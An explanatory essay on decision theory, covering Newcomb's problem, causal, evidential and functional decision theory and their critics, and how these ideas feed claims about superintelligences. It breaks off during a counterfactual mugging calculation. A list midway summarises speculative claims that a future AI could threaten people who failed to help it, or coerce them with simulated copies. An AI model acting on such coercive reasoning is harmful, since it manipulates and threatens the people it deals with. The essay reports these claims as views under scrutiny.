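# Acausal influence and superintelligence: what decision theory does and does not imply

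## Newcomb's problem, decision theories and the claims about superintelligences

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the outcome. Rival decision theories usually agree, because an act that is evidence of good results usually also causes them. They disagree in unusual cases where a choice is strong evidence about something it cannot cause, such as a prediction already made or the decision of a very similar agent far away. Writers who think an agent should consider such connections when choosing call them acausal influence, a disputed relation in which an event depends on a choice evidentially or logically, but not causally. Much of the current interest in acausal influence comes from claims about how superintelligences, minds that far outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task, would deal with one another and with us.

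### Expected utility

Nearly every version of decision theory starts from expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent performs the act. For someone whose utility is proportional to money, a raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of paying $50 is worth $5, so they should buy it at $4 but not at $6.

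The difficulty is in how to interpret "if the agent performs the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities therefore have to depend on the act, and they can do so in two ways. The act may help cause the outcome, as studying helps cause a pass, or it may only be evidence for the outcome. Coin tosses illustrate the relation of evidence without causation. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more likely, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

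### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised Newcomb's problem, which separates what a choice causes from what it is evidence for. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

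You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). You know that a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice some time ago, and that it put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

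| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's identity matters little. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed comments by Nozick in which the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains before guessing. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, which comes out of later online discussion, the predictor is Omega, who never plays with the same person twice. This rules out one-boxing to earn a better forecast in a later game.

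Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. For an act *a* and its possible outcomes *o*, with U for utility, the two formulas are:

EDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

CDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

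The sum is over all outcomes. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the news that you do *a*. P(*o* | do(*a*)) is its probability if you intervene to do *a* and everything your act does not cause stays as it was. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) trace the whole disagreement to one term, the probability of a hidden state of the world, which here is the contents of the opaque box. EDT lets this probability vary with the act, while CDT uses the same probability for every act.

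Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and let utility be dollars. EDT then gives:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

For CDT the 99% drops out, since taking a box now does not reach back and fill it. Let *q* be the probability, before you choose, that the million is already there:

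- one box: *q* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *q*, so a causal decision theorist does not need to know how accurate the predictor is.

An evidential decision theorist does need to know how accurate the predictor is, but accuracy slightly better than chance is enough to favor one-boxing. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy. The expected value of one-boxing is 1,000,000*p*. The expected value of two-boxing is 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, so *p* must be above 0.5005, which is a twentieth of a percentage point better than a coin toss. Many of the *Scientific American* readers who wrote in did this calculation and saw no further puzzle. The threshold depends on the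 stakes (with $500,000 in the transparent box it would be 75%) and on treating each extra dollar as equally valuable.

EDT's recommendation depends on the correlation between your choice and the box's contents, though, and a predictor can be accurate without one. The Princeton philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, put the condition more carefully in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). On his account, EDT favours one box when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, its accuracy must exceed 50.05%. Now suppose a predictor always puts the million in, and nine people in ten take one box. This predictor is right 90% of the time, but EDT still recommends taking both boxes, because your choice is no evidence of what is inside.

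### Dominance, and "why ain'cha rich?"

The standard argument for two-boxing appeals to dominance. The predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change whether the million is in the opaque box. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. You are $1,000 better off either way, so taking both seems like the right choice. Nozick added a version in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and somebody has been looking at the contents for a week before you choose. It is hard to believe that the onlooker changes your problem, or that a friend who could see the contents would want you to leave the $1,000 behind.

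One-boxers can point out that the student who skipped his revision also reasoned by dominance. The principle needs a restriction, and the natural one is to apply it only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts, which they are not in Newcomb's problem. Nozick once proposed this restriction himself, but rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also brings a leaning towards scholarly life. T had neither. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and mildly prefers graduate school. Choosing it would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick called the reasoning that he should therefore play baseball "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does now changes who his father is.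 Lewis charged more generally that the non-causal theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Nozick was more cautious about what the example proves. He warned that whatever makes Newcomb's problem feel harder than the case of the two fathers could also be a reason to decide it differently.

One-boxers' standard argument is to ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart, the taunt that gave Lewis his title. People who take one box tend to leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both tend to leave with $1,000. A theory of rational choice whose followers predictably end up poor looks like a bad theory. Two-boxers accept these figures and take both boxes anyway, expecting to leave with $1,000. They reply, in an argument Lewis quotes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich,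 and that rational people are not to blame for this. By the time two-boxers choose, there is no million for them to turn down. The economist William Bamberger made a related objection in a letter to *Scientific American*. He complained that one-boxers compare the average takings of two groups of people, when they should compare what a given person would get from each act.

Lewis did not think the reply would persuade anyone who was not already a two-boxer. Suppose the predictor announces that the million will go to people who make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. Once you believe the announcement, making the rewarded choice is the best news you could have, so EDT recommends it, which makes the game impossible. A predictor can impoverish followers of CDT even with full warning, but cannot do the same to followers of EDT. Evidentialists therefore never have to grant that a rational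 agent can see the riches going to the irrational. Lewis called the dispute a standoff and remained a two-boxer.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, a causal theorist can agree that you should cultivate a disposition to one-box if you know in advance that you will face the predictor, because the disposition causes the forecast. But the causal theorist denies that one-boxing is rational once the forecast has been made.

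Opinion remains split. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Philosophers lean towards two-boxing. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing, and in a 2020 survey of the profession the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%. An argument that works only for one-boxers therefore starts from a premise that a large share of specialists reject, although these surveys don't establish which choice is right.

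### Minds that can be copied and predicted

Newcomb's predictor is a fairy-tale figure. Two further assumptions bring the case closer to something that might really happen, at least among machines.

One is that a mind is a computation, meaning that your decisions come from a pattern of information processing that someone could in principle copy, run on other hardware or work out in advance. This is hardly controversial for software. Two offices that run the same deterministic payroll program on the same figures will print the same payslips, though no signal passes between them. Everitt and colleagues describe the decisions of artificial agents that run the same source code as logically connected. For human beings, the idea is a philosophical thesis that combines several claims. Someone might accept that a good enough model of your brain would output your choices, and still doubt that the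 model would feel anything or that it would be you. Prediction requires only that the choices match. Arguments about simulated people usually also require that the simulations have experiences, as does Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation.

The other assumption is that a superintelligence could predict other agents well. People do this to a degree, as when employers judge who will be trustworthy, and an AI is in principle easier to predict because the predictor may have its code. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give the example of an AI whose programmers can tell with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. They consider this a Newcomb-like situation, and they care about such situations because a superintelligent system that decided badly at a critical moment could do catastrophic damage. A physicist who wrote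 to Nozick objected that the predictor would need to know about every light signal on its way to your eyes, which would require information that travels faster than light. This is a fair objection to perfect prediction, but the arithmetic above also works for predictors that are far from perfect.

This reasoning is harder to extend to superintelligences in other galaxies than it may seem. Nozick's predictor measures your brain, and the programmers have the code. An agent that never observes you has no such information, so it has to reason from what sorts of mind tend to arise and how they think. It might guess that most minds like yours cooperate and be right nine times in ten, but its guess, like the lazy predictor's, would not depend on what you in particular decide. Bargaining is harder still, because each party has to predict the other, and a human is poorly equipped to predict a superintelligence.

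### From the boxes to the claims

Work on cooperation connected Newcomb's problem to claims about superintelligences. In the prisoner's dilemma, two separated people each gain by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that this amounts to two Newcomb problems side by side. In *Scientific American* in 1983, Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know each other to be equally rational should expect to reach the same answer and should therefore cooperate.

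From about 2009, contributors to the online forum *Less Wrong* took up the subject, often with artificial agents in mind. Vladimir Nesov's May 2009 post "Counterfactual Mugging" bears on updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best before you received your present information. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, later cited the post. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) set out a third theory, FDT. Under FDT, you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, so you should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

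Writers who combine evidential or logical reasons for action with copyable minds, capable predictors and, in several cases, a universe large enough to hold a great many agents have arrived at some strange conclusions:

- You should help the values of distant agents you will never meet, because your doing so is evidence that similar agents do the same for yours (evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL).
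- Superintelligences that cannot communicate can still exchange favours, each acting on its prediction of the other (acausal trade).
- An AI that does not yet exist can threaten people alive today, because those people can predict how it would treat anyone who had failed to help it (an acausal threat).
- A powerful agent can gain leverage over someone by making or promising simulated copies, so that the person doubts being the original (simulation capture).
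- A moral order already holds at the scale of all that exists, because superintelligences that reason about one another converge on common norms, which reflect the preferences of what Bostrom calls the cosmic host, the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at that scale.
- No one can escape moral luck, the situation in which a person is rightly judged for something that depends on factors outside their control, because what our choices amount to depends on what correlated agents elsewhere do.

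## Whether a choice can influence what it does not cause

These conclusions all depend on evaluating a choice by more than what it causes. Newcomb's problem is an awkward test of that idea because it is hard to know how to think about the predictor. The same disagreement arises in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself, which has no predictor.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their paper on FDT with an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each has to cooperate or defect, and each wants as much money as she can get for herself. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. If you are one of the twins, your payoffs are:

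| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so a causal reasoner defects. Her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because she could infer from her own cooperation that her twin had cooperated too. She and her twin get $1,000,000 each.

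With an exact copy this inference is certain. To see how much of it survives when the copy is imperfect, let *c* be the probability that your twin cooperates given that you do, and *d* the probability that she cooperates given that you defect. An evidential reasoner compares:

- cooperating: *c* × $1,000,000
- defecting: *d* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *d*) × $1,000 = *d* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when (*c* − *d*) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, so *c* − *d* must be above 0.001. Lewis gave the same margin for Newcomb's problem. Frequent matching is not enough without this gap, as in the case of the predictor who always puts the million in.

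Now suppose the copying process works with probability *s*, in which case your twin does whatever you do. If it fails, she cooperates with probability one half, independently of you. The gap between *c* and *d* is then *s*.

| Chance that the copy is faithful | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 1% | $505,000 | $496,000 |
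| 0.1% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.05% | $500,250 | $500,750 |

The threshold is this low only because your twin's cooperation is worth a thousand times what you gain by defecting. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses more ordinary stakes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Two clones get five years in prison each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If your clone is as likely to match you when you confess as when you stay silent, an evidential reasoner who wants the shortest expected sentence stays silent only if that probability is above five in seven, or about 71%. An argument about agents who merely resemble you therefore needs estimates of both the stakes and the resemblance.

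### Writing on a distant whiteboard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the case of the exact copy shows that CDT is wrong. Suppose you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Somebody makes a perfect copy of you, puts it too far away for light to travel between you in time, and gives you both identical inputs, including a room, some markers and a whiteboard. If you want a sentence to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you only have to write it on yours. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail, however erratically you behaved. Carlsmith calls this "control", although nothing you do affects the other room.

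In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, both players choose alike, so only two of the four cells in the payoff table are possible. A causal reasoner still uses all four. If she is 99% sure that her copy will defect, she values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000, so she defects. Yet she also knows that she will receive $1 million if she cooperates, so she has no reason to expect $10,000. Carlsmith finds it silly to base a choice on figures one does not believe. He adds that nobody in this case is rewarding irrationality. His argument is just as good after the copying as before, so he is not advising anyone to commit in advance.

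Carlsmith extends this to the past. Suppose you were copied on Monday and make your choice on Friday. If you later run an untouched backup of your Monday state on Friday's inputs, it will do what you did. So on Friday you decide what your Monday state leads to, although that was already fixed on Monday. Carlsmith relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it. In a deterministic world the future is as fixed as the past, yet we still say that people control parts of the future by choosing. He sees no good reason to deny that they also control parts of the past, though he does not think the past changes.

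Carlsmith does not think the copy has to be exact. If you wear a blue hat and your copy wears a red one, you may no longer write the same things on your boards, but you will very probably still press the same button. He is less sure about a case where a light tells you that your copy has already chosen. You have then seen something the copy did not see, and it may lead you to think that there is nothing left to influence. It is then an open question whether your cooperating would still be evidence that the copy cooperated.

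Nate Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper, replied that the influence seems magical because of a mistaken picture of who is choosing. Carlsmith uses "you" for one body in one room. Soares argues that if the same mind is running in two rooms, no further fact settles which body is you. On his view, you are in both rooms, and when you act, both bodies move.

Most agents are not copies of you, but they may share the part of your mind that settles a simple decision. Soares's example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after the stag and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If he and Carlsmith played it, both would recognize the game, do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. On his account, the calculation determines what both players do, without either controlling the other. They would fail if they had to draw matching pictures, because too much else about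 each of them would affect what they drew. Soares therefore claims that the decision procedure he follows controls what happens after each point at which something runs it, and that some of those points may be in his past. He does not claim that he, with all his particular memories and habits, controls the past.

Carlsmith answered that he identifies with his whole self, so a distant agent who shares his procedure would still feel to him like somebody else. He suspected that the remaining disagreement was about how best to talk.

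### Choosing the output of a function

FDT turns Soares's picture into a method. Yudkowsky and Soares start from two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which agree because, like the two offices' payroll programs, they compute the same function. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from coincidence, such as both calculators being pink, since buying a green one instead would not have changed the other's colour. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, so what someone copies from a calculator's display depends on its output in both ways.

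Applied to the twins, the method goes like this:

1. Draw a graph with a node for each relevant fact and arrows to show what depends on what. Include a node for the output of your decision procedure on the inputs you now have. Arrows run from it to your act and to your twin's act.
2. Set that node to "cooperate" and recompute everything downstream. Both of you cooperate, and you receive $1,000,000.
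3. Set it to "defect" and recompute. Both of you defect, and you receive $1,000.
4. Do whatever gave the higher expected utility, which is to cooperate.

A causal reasoner performs the same operation on the node for her own physical act instead. No arrow runs from that node to the twin, so the twin's act doesn't change. If the twin is an imperfect copy, the arrow from the decision procedure to the twin's act holds only with some probability. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes the twin's place because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure.

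Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in the method. A mathematical function has its outputs by necessity, so if yours returns "cooperate" on these inputs, supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible, and there is no accepted account of what follows from them. Researchers have a developed theory of how to find the arrows in causal graphs by observation and experiment, but no comparable theory for the arrows that leave a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the right graph, and they describe finding it as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They take some encouragement from mathematicians, who reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the supposition may be contradictory.

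Schwarz sees little help for FDT in mathematical proofs. When mathematicians suppose something false in a proof, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended taking both of Newcomb's boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He also asks whether we can imagine FDT giving a different answer to one problem while holding its answers to other problems fixed. If we can't, the theory could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

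Carlsmith's argument raises a related worry. He rules out the mismatched cells because the set-up makes them impossible. But the program is deterministic, so one of the two matching cells is also impossible, and the agent can weigh them against each other only because she does not yet know which one it is. That ignorance is enough for an evidential reasoner, who asks what each choice would tell her and never has to suppose that a function returns an output it does not actually return. The case for cooperating with a copy can therefore hold even if nobody completes FDT.

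It is also unclear which systems the output node should affect. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two compute the same function if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, and different functions if they use it as we do. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which function the foreign calculator computes, because a physical process runs a particular algorithm only under some interpretation of its inputs and outputs. Whether your twin or your predictor runs your algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and so would FDT's advice.

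His other example bears more directly on agents who are only similar. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor fills the boxes by nationality. Her forecasts may beat chance, but she does not run or model anybody's decision procedure. On its natural reading, FDT then agrees with CDT that you should take both boxes. Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, suggested to MacAskill that defenders could accept this. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her predictions. Demski also argued that causal theorists take their graphs as given too, and that they would face the same problem in a world that could be described entirely in mathematics. He has a point about the foundations, but in practice causal theorists have worked-out methods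 for drawing their graphs, which defenders of FDT lack.

### Evidence without influence

A causal theorist can agree with all of this about how copies behave. She holds that your twin would act the same way whatever you chose, and that your choice only gives you information about your twin's act.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* isolates this point with a choice between two boxes that have the same contents. Both contain $100 if an accurate predictor foresaw that you would take the left-hand box, and $10 if she foresaw that you would take the right-hand one. Taking the left-hand box is better news by $90, so an evidential reasoner would pay up to $90 to take it instead of the other. If you could see $100 in each box while a friend did this, you would see her paying to have the left-hand $100 instead of the right-hand $100. Her payment would be just as pointless if you saw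 $10 in each.

Gallow also explains why the left-hand box is tempting. As you waver, you grow more confident that the boxes hold $100 when you lean toward the left-hand box and less confident when you lean toward the right. You control that confidence because you control what you will choose. The temptation comes from mistaking this for control over the money.

If the same onlooker stands outside the twins' rooms and knows what your twin has done, she also knows that defecting would leave you $1,000 richer than cooperating. The argument is harder to make when the twin is an exact copy, because an onlooker who has seen the twin's choice also knows yours and can hardly regard it as open. But causal theorists can reply that knowing what someone will do does not make it the best thing for that person to do.

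Two-boxers reply that one-boxers get the million dollars because the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite the philosopher James Joyce for this reply, agree that a bad decision rule can do well if someone rewards people for following it. For example, a reliable predictor might enrich everyone who picks the option that comes first alphabetically, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to choose in general. They consider Newcomb's problem different because the reward depends only on which boxes the predictor expects you to take, not on how you decide. The twin case is even harder to describe as rewarding irrationality, since the only other person in it faces the same choice as you.

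Schwarz thinks that confessing is the rational act for his clones, even though clones who stayed silent would serve less time. He refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and questioned its claim that FDT outperforms its rivals. Which theory does better depends on how one measures performance. If followers of each theory face the same boxes with the same contents, the causal reasoner does better. If you compare whole lives, the FDT follower often does better, because other people's predictions about her bring her better opportunities. Even then, she could do worse if someone set out to punish users of FDT.

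Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to do badly even though nobody sets out to punish anyone. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably have had none, and you would probably not exist. So FDT recommends that you have children and be miserable. A causal reasoner in your position takes her existence as given, so she has no children and is happier.

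On Schwarz's view, someone who wanted to build agents that cooperate with their copies would not need FDT, because she could change what the agents care about. Suppose you and your twin in the table above each valued the other's dollars as much as your own. If your twin cooperates, the joint total is $2,000,000 if you cooperate and $1,001,000 if you defect. If your twin defects, the totals are $1,001,000 and $2,000. Cooperating is better either way, so a causal reasoner will cooperate. This is a good solution for someone designing agents, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, because he stipulated that his copies were selfish.

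### The smoking lesion

Nozick's case of the two fathers has a close relative in the smoking lesion. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. You value smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. If smoking were a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining a sure sign of its absence, the evidential sums would be:

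- smoking: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000
- abstaining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

EDT gives these values to two-boxing and one-boxing when the predictor is 99% accurate. But abstaining looks as absurd as playing baseball to get a healthier father. If Newcomb's problem is like this one, one-boxing and cooperating with a twin should look absurd too.

A reasoner who follows functional decision theory smokes in the smoking lesion problem and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor bases its forecast on a model of the reasoner's decision, whereas the lesion does not model anything. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that even a causal reasoner should accept. A causal reasoner would commit to one-boxing before the forecast, but she would not commit to abstaining from smoking before the cancer spreads, because that would not improve her odds.

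Evidential reasoners can reply with the tickle defence. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, so feeling that urge (the "tickle") is already evidence that you have the lesion. Suppose 90 of every 100 people who feel the urge have the lesion, and that among them the lesion is equally common in smokers and abstainers. If you feel the urge, your chance of having the lesion is then 90% whether or not you smoke, and an evidential reasoner who knows this will smoke. As Schwarz notes, the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that EDT would give the wrong advice only in very unusual medical cases.

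The defence works only if you can detect what is pushing you. If the lesion changed your preferences in a way you could not observe, smoking might still be new evidence that you have it. The defence may also prove too much. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the best-known version, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, leads an evidential reasoner to take both boxes as well as to smoke. But the defence does not seem to apply to the case of an exact copy. She feels the same tickle as you and then deliberates in the same way, so noticing the tickle does not break the connection between your choice and hers unless it also tells you how the deliberation will end.

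### Bets on the past and on the laws

Ahmed's cases challenge CDT without using predictors or copies. Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes one of them. You are certain that the world is deterministic, and you can raise your arm or leave it down. Either act places a bet on P, the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws of nature, makes it inevitable that you leave your arm down.

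| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave it down | $1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, P must be false and you lose $1. If you leave it down, P must be true and you win $1, so leaving it down looks like the obvious choice. But P concerns yesterday and the laws of nature, neither of which you can affect, so a causal reasoner gives P the same probability *p* under both acts. For her, raising her arm is worth 11*p* − 1 and leaving it down is worth 11*p* − 10, so she raises it and is certain to lose $1.

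In Ahmed's other case, you are confident that a certain deterministic theory is the true system of laws. You can affirm it or deny it, and you want only to say something true. Affirming it seems the only sensible choice. Suppose that you affirm the theory and that it is true. To work out what would have happened if you had denied it, many causal theorists follow Lewis in holding the past fixed and allowing a small violation of the laws, so that you can act differently. The theory would then have been false, and your denial true. By this reasoning, a denial would be true whenever an affirmation would, so CDT never ranks affirming above denying.

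In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz agrees that you should affirm the laws but not that you should let the past determine what you do with your arm. He sees the bet on the past as Newcomb's problem, with the state of the ancient universe serving as the prediction. He suspects that Ahmed's way of telling the story encourages the opposite view. If a bookmaker settled the bet by looking at your arm, the payment would depend on your act, and a causal reasoner would leave her arm down like anyone else. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what you should do in the case of the laws, because the suppositions that CDT relies on are undefined there, and he leans towards the same answer for the past.

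Other causal theorists revise the account of conditionals. The philosopher Cian Dorr holds that if you had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. This yields Ahmed's verdict in both cases. Schwarz objects that he does not see what would recommend your act, since nothing good would happen because of it. Kment shows that the revision is vulnerable to another bet, on whether the true laws and the actual state of the world yesterday together make your act inevitable.

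Kment's solution combines the two theories. He argues that when you evaluate an act, you should hold fixed every fact that your decision does not causally affect and assume that the act is compatible with all of them. This amounts to following EDT if those facts already determine what you will do, and CDT if they leave your act open. Someone who is unsure averages the two evaluations, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. The rule favours cooperating in Carlsmith's case of deterministic copies. But Kment's premises are all causal, and he would still count the distant copy's choice among the facts that yours does not affect.

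### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection concerns a feature of FDT that the twin case does not show. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and planned to put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box and so put the bomb in the left one. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice or predict you again.

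Causal and evidential reasoners both pay the $100, but a functional reasoner takes the box with the bomb in it. The others read the note and rule out every possibility in which there is no bomb. She uses the note only to identify which output she is choosing, which is what her procedure does when it reads such a note. The simulation ran the same procedure, so if the output is "left", the predictor almost certainly left no bomb and she pays nothing. If the output is "right", she pays $100. Judged this way, going left is better unless burning to death is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

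MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decent theory should respect: when you know for certain what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. He finds the recommendation worse than any problem with EDT or CDT.

Demski replied that a bet can be good even if it sometimes loses. Before the predictor acts, anyone would prefer to be the sort of agent who goes left, because the odds are a trillion trillion to one in that agent's favor. On this view, someone who then finds a bomb is like a gambler who complains about an excellent bet after seeing the dice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by appealing to subjunctive dependence, since the predictor and the agent both depend on the agent's decision procedure. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendations but drops the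 claim that they come from decision theory. It presents them as a way of cooperating with your past self, much as people keep promises after they have received the benefit.

FDT's treatment of observations looks better in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival, though she cannot enforce the deal. Causal and evidential reasoners would see nothing to gain by paying once they were safe, so the driver, who foresees this, leaves them behind. A functional reasoner would pay, so the driver takes her. Many people agree with the functional reasoner here but reject her verdict in MacAskill's case, although she reaches both verdicts in the same way.

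The objection from the bomb case works only if the simulated chooser saw what you see. If the simulation saw no bomb and no note, its input differed from yours, so your response to the note could not have affected the forecast, and even a functional reasoner can pay the $100.

Soares has argued that "you turn down a guaranteed gain" is the wrong complaint to make against his side. In the desert case, he thinks that if the driver predicts accurately, refusing to pay means dying in the desert, not being in the city with an extra $1,000. He accepts that a critic could fairly call this a mistake about what would happen, since he is already in the city when he chooses. That is close to Schwarz's view that in such cases, an outcome you can already see did not happen is no longer among your options.

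### What the word "influence" settles

Part of this dispute is about what "influence" means. Carlsmith says that you control your copy, Soares says that a shared procedure controls you both, and Gallow would call the control an illusion. They could all accept that exact copies will match and that neither copy's choice causes the other's. You do not influence your copy if "influence" means causing, but you do if it means that her choice varies with yours across the possibilities you are weighing. Choosing between these definitions does not settle which button you should press.

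The practical question is which probability of her cooperating to use when you work out the value of each act. A causal reasoner uses one figure for both acts, and an evidential reasoner uses *c* for cooperating and *d* for defecting. The difference shows up in what they do:

| | Exact twin | Smoking lesion | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Defect | Smoke | Pay the $100 |
| EDT | Cooperate | Abstain, unless the tickle defence applies | Pay the $100 |
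| FDT | Cooperate | Smoke | Take the bomb |

Someone can cooperate with her twin while denying that she influences anyone, as an evidential reasoner does. She can also cooperate without accepting FDT's advice about the bomb, because that advice depends on evaluating a choice as though she had not yet learned what she now knows, and cooperating with her twin does not require this.

Causal and functional decision theorists will still disagree about the bomb and the twin after the definitions are clear. Schwarz concedes that he cannot prove his verdicts from premises that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept, and he does not think they can prove theirs to him.

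## Which decision theory a superintelligence would follow

To cooperate with your twin, you only have to treat your own choice as evidence of hers. The claims about superintelligences require that real superintelligences would act on such evidence, or on the logical connections that FDT describes, not just that they ought to. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) separates the question of which decision theory is right from the question of how to implement one in a machine. A machine could be better than every human at physics and persuasion and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

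A superintelligence might act on acausal considerations because its developers built or trained it to, or because it started out as a causal reasoner and found a reason to rewrite itself. Either way, many of the claims also depend on it choosing updatelessly, which is the most disputed assumption.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging, from Nesov's 2009 post, is similar to the bomb case but less extreme. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it gives you $1,000,000 if it predicts you would have paid it $5 on heads. On heads, it asks you for the $5. You know all of this, the coin has landed heads, and you will never meet the predictor again.

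Before the toss, the two policies had these values:

- paying on heads: 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50
- refusing on heads: $0

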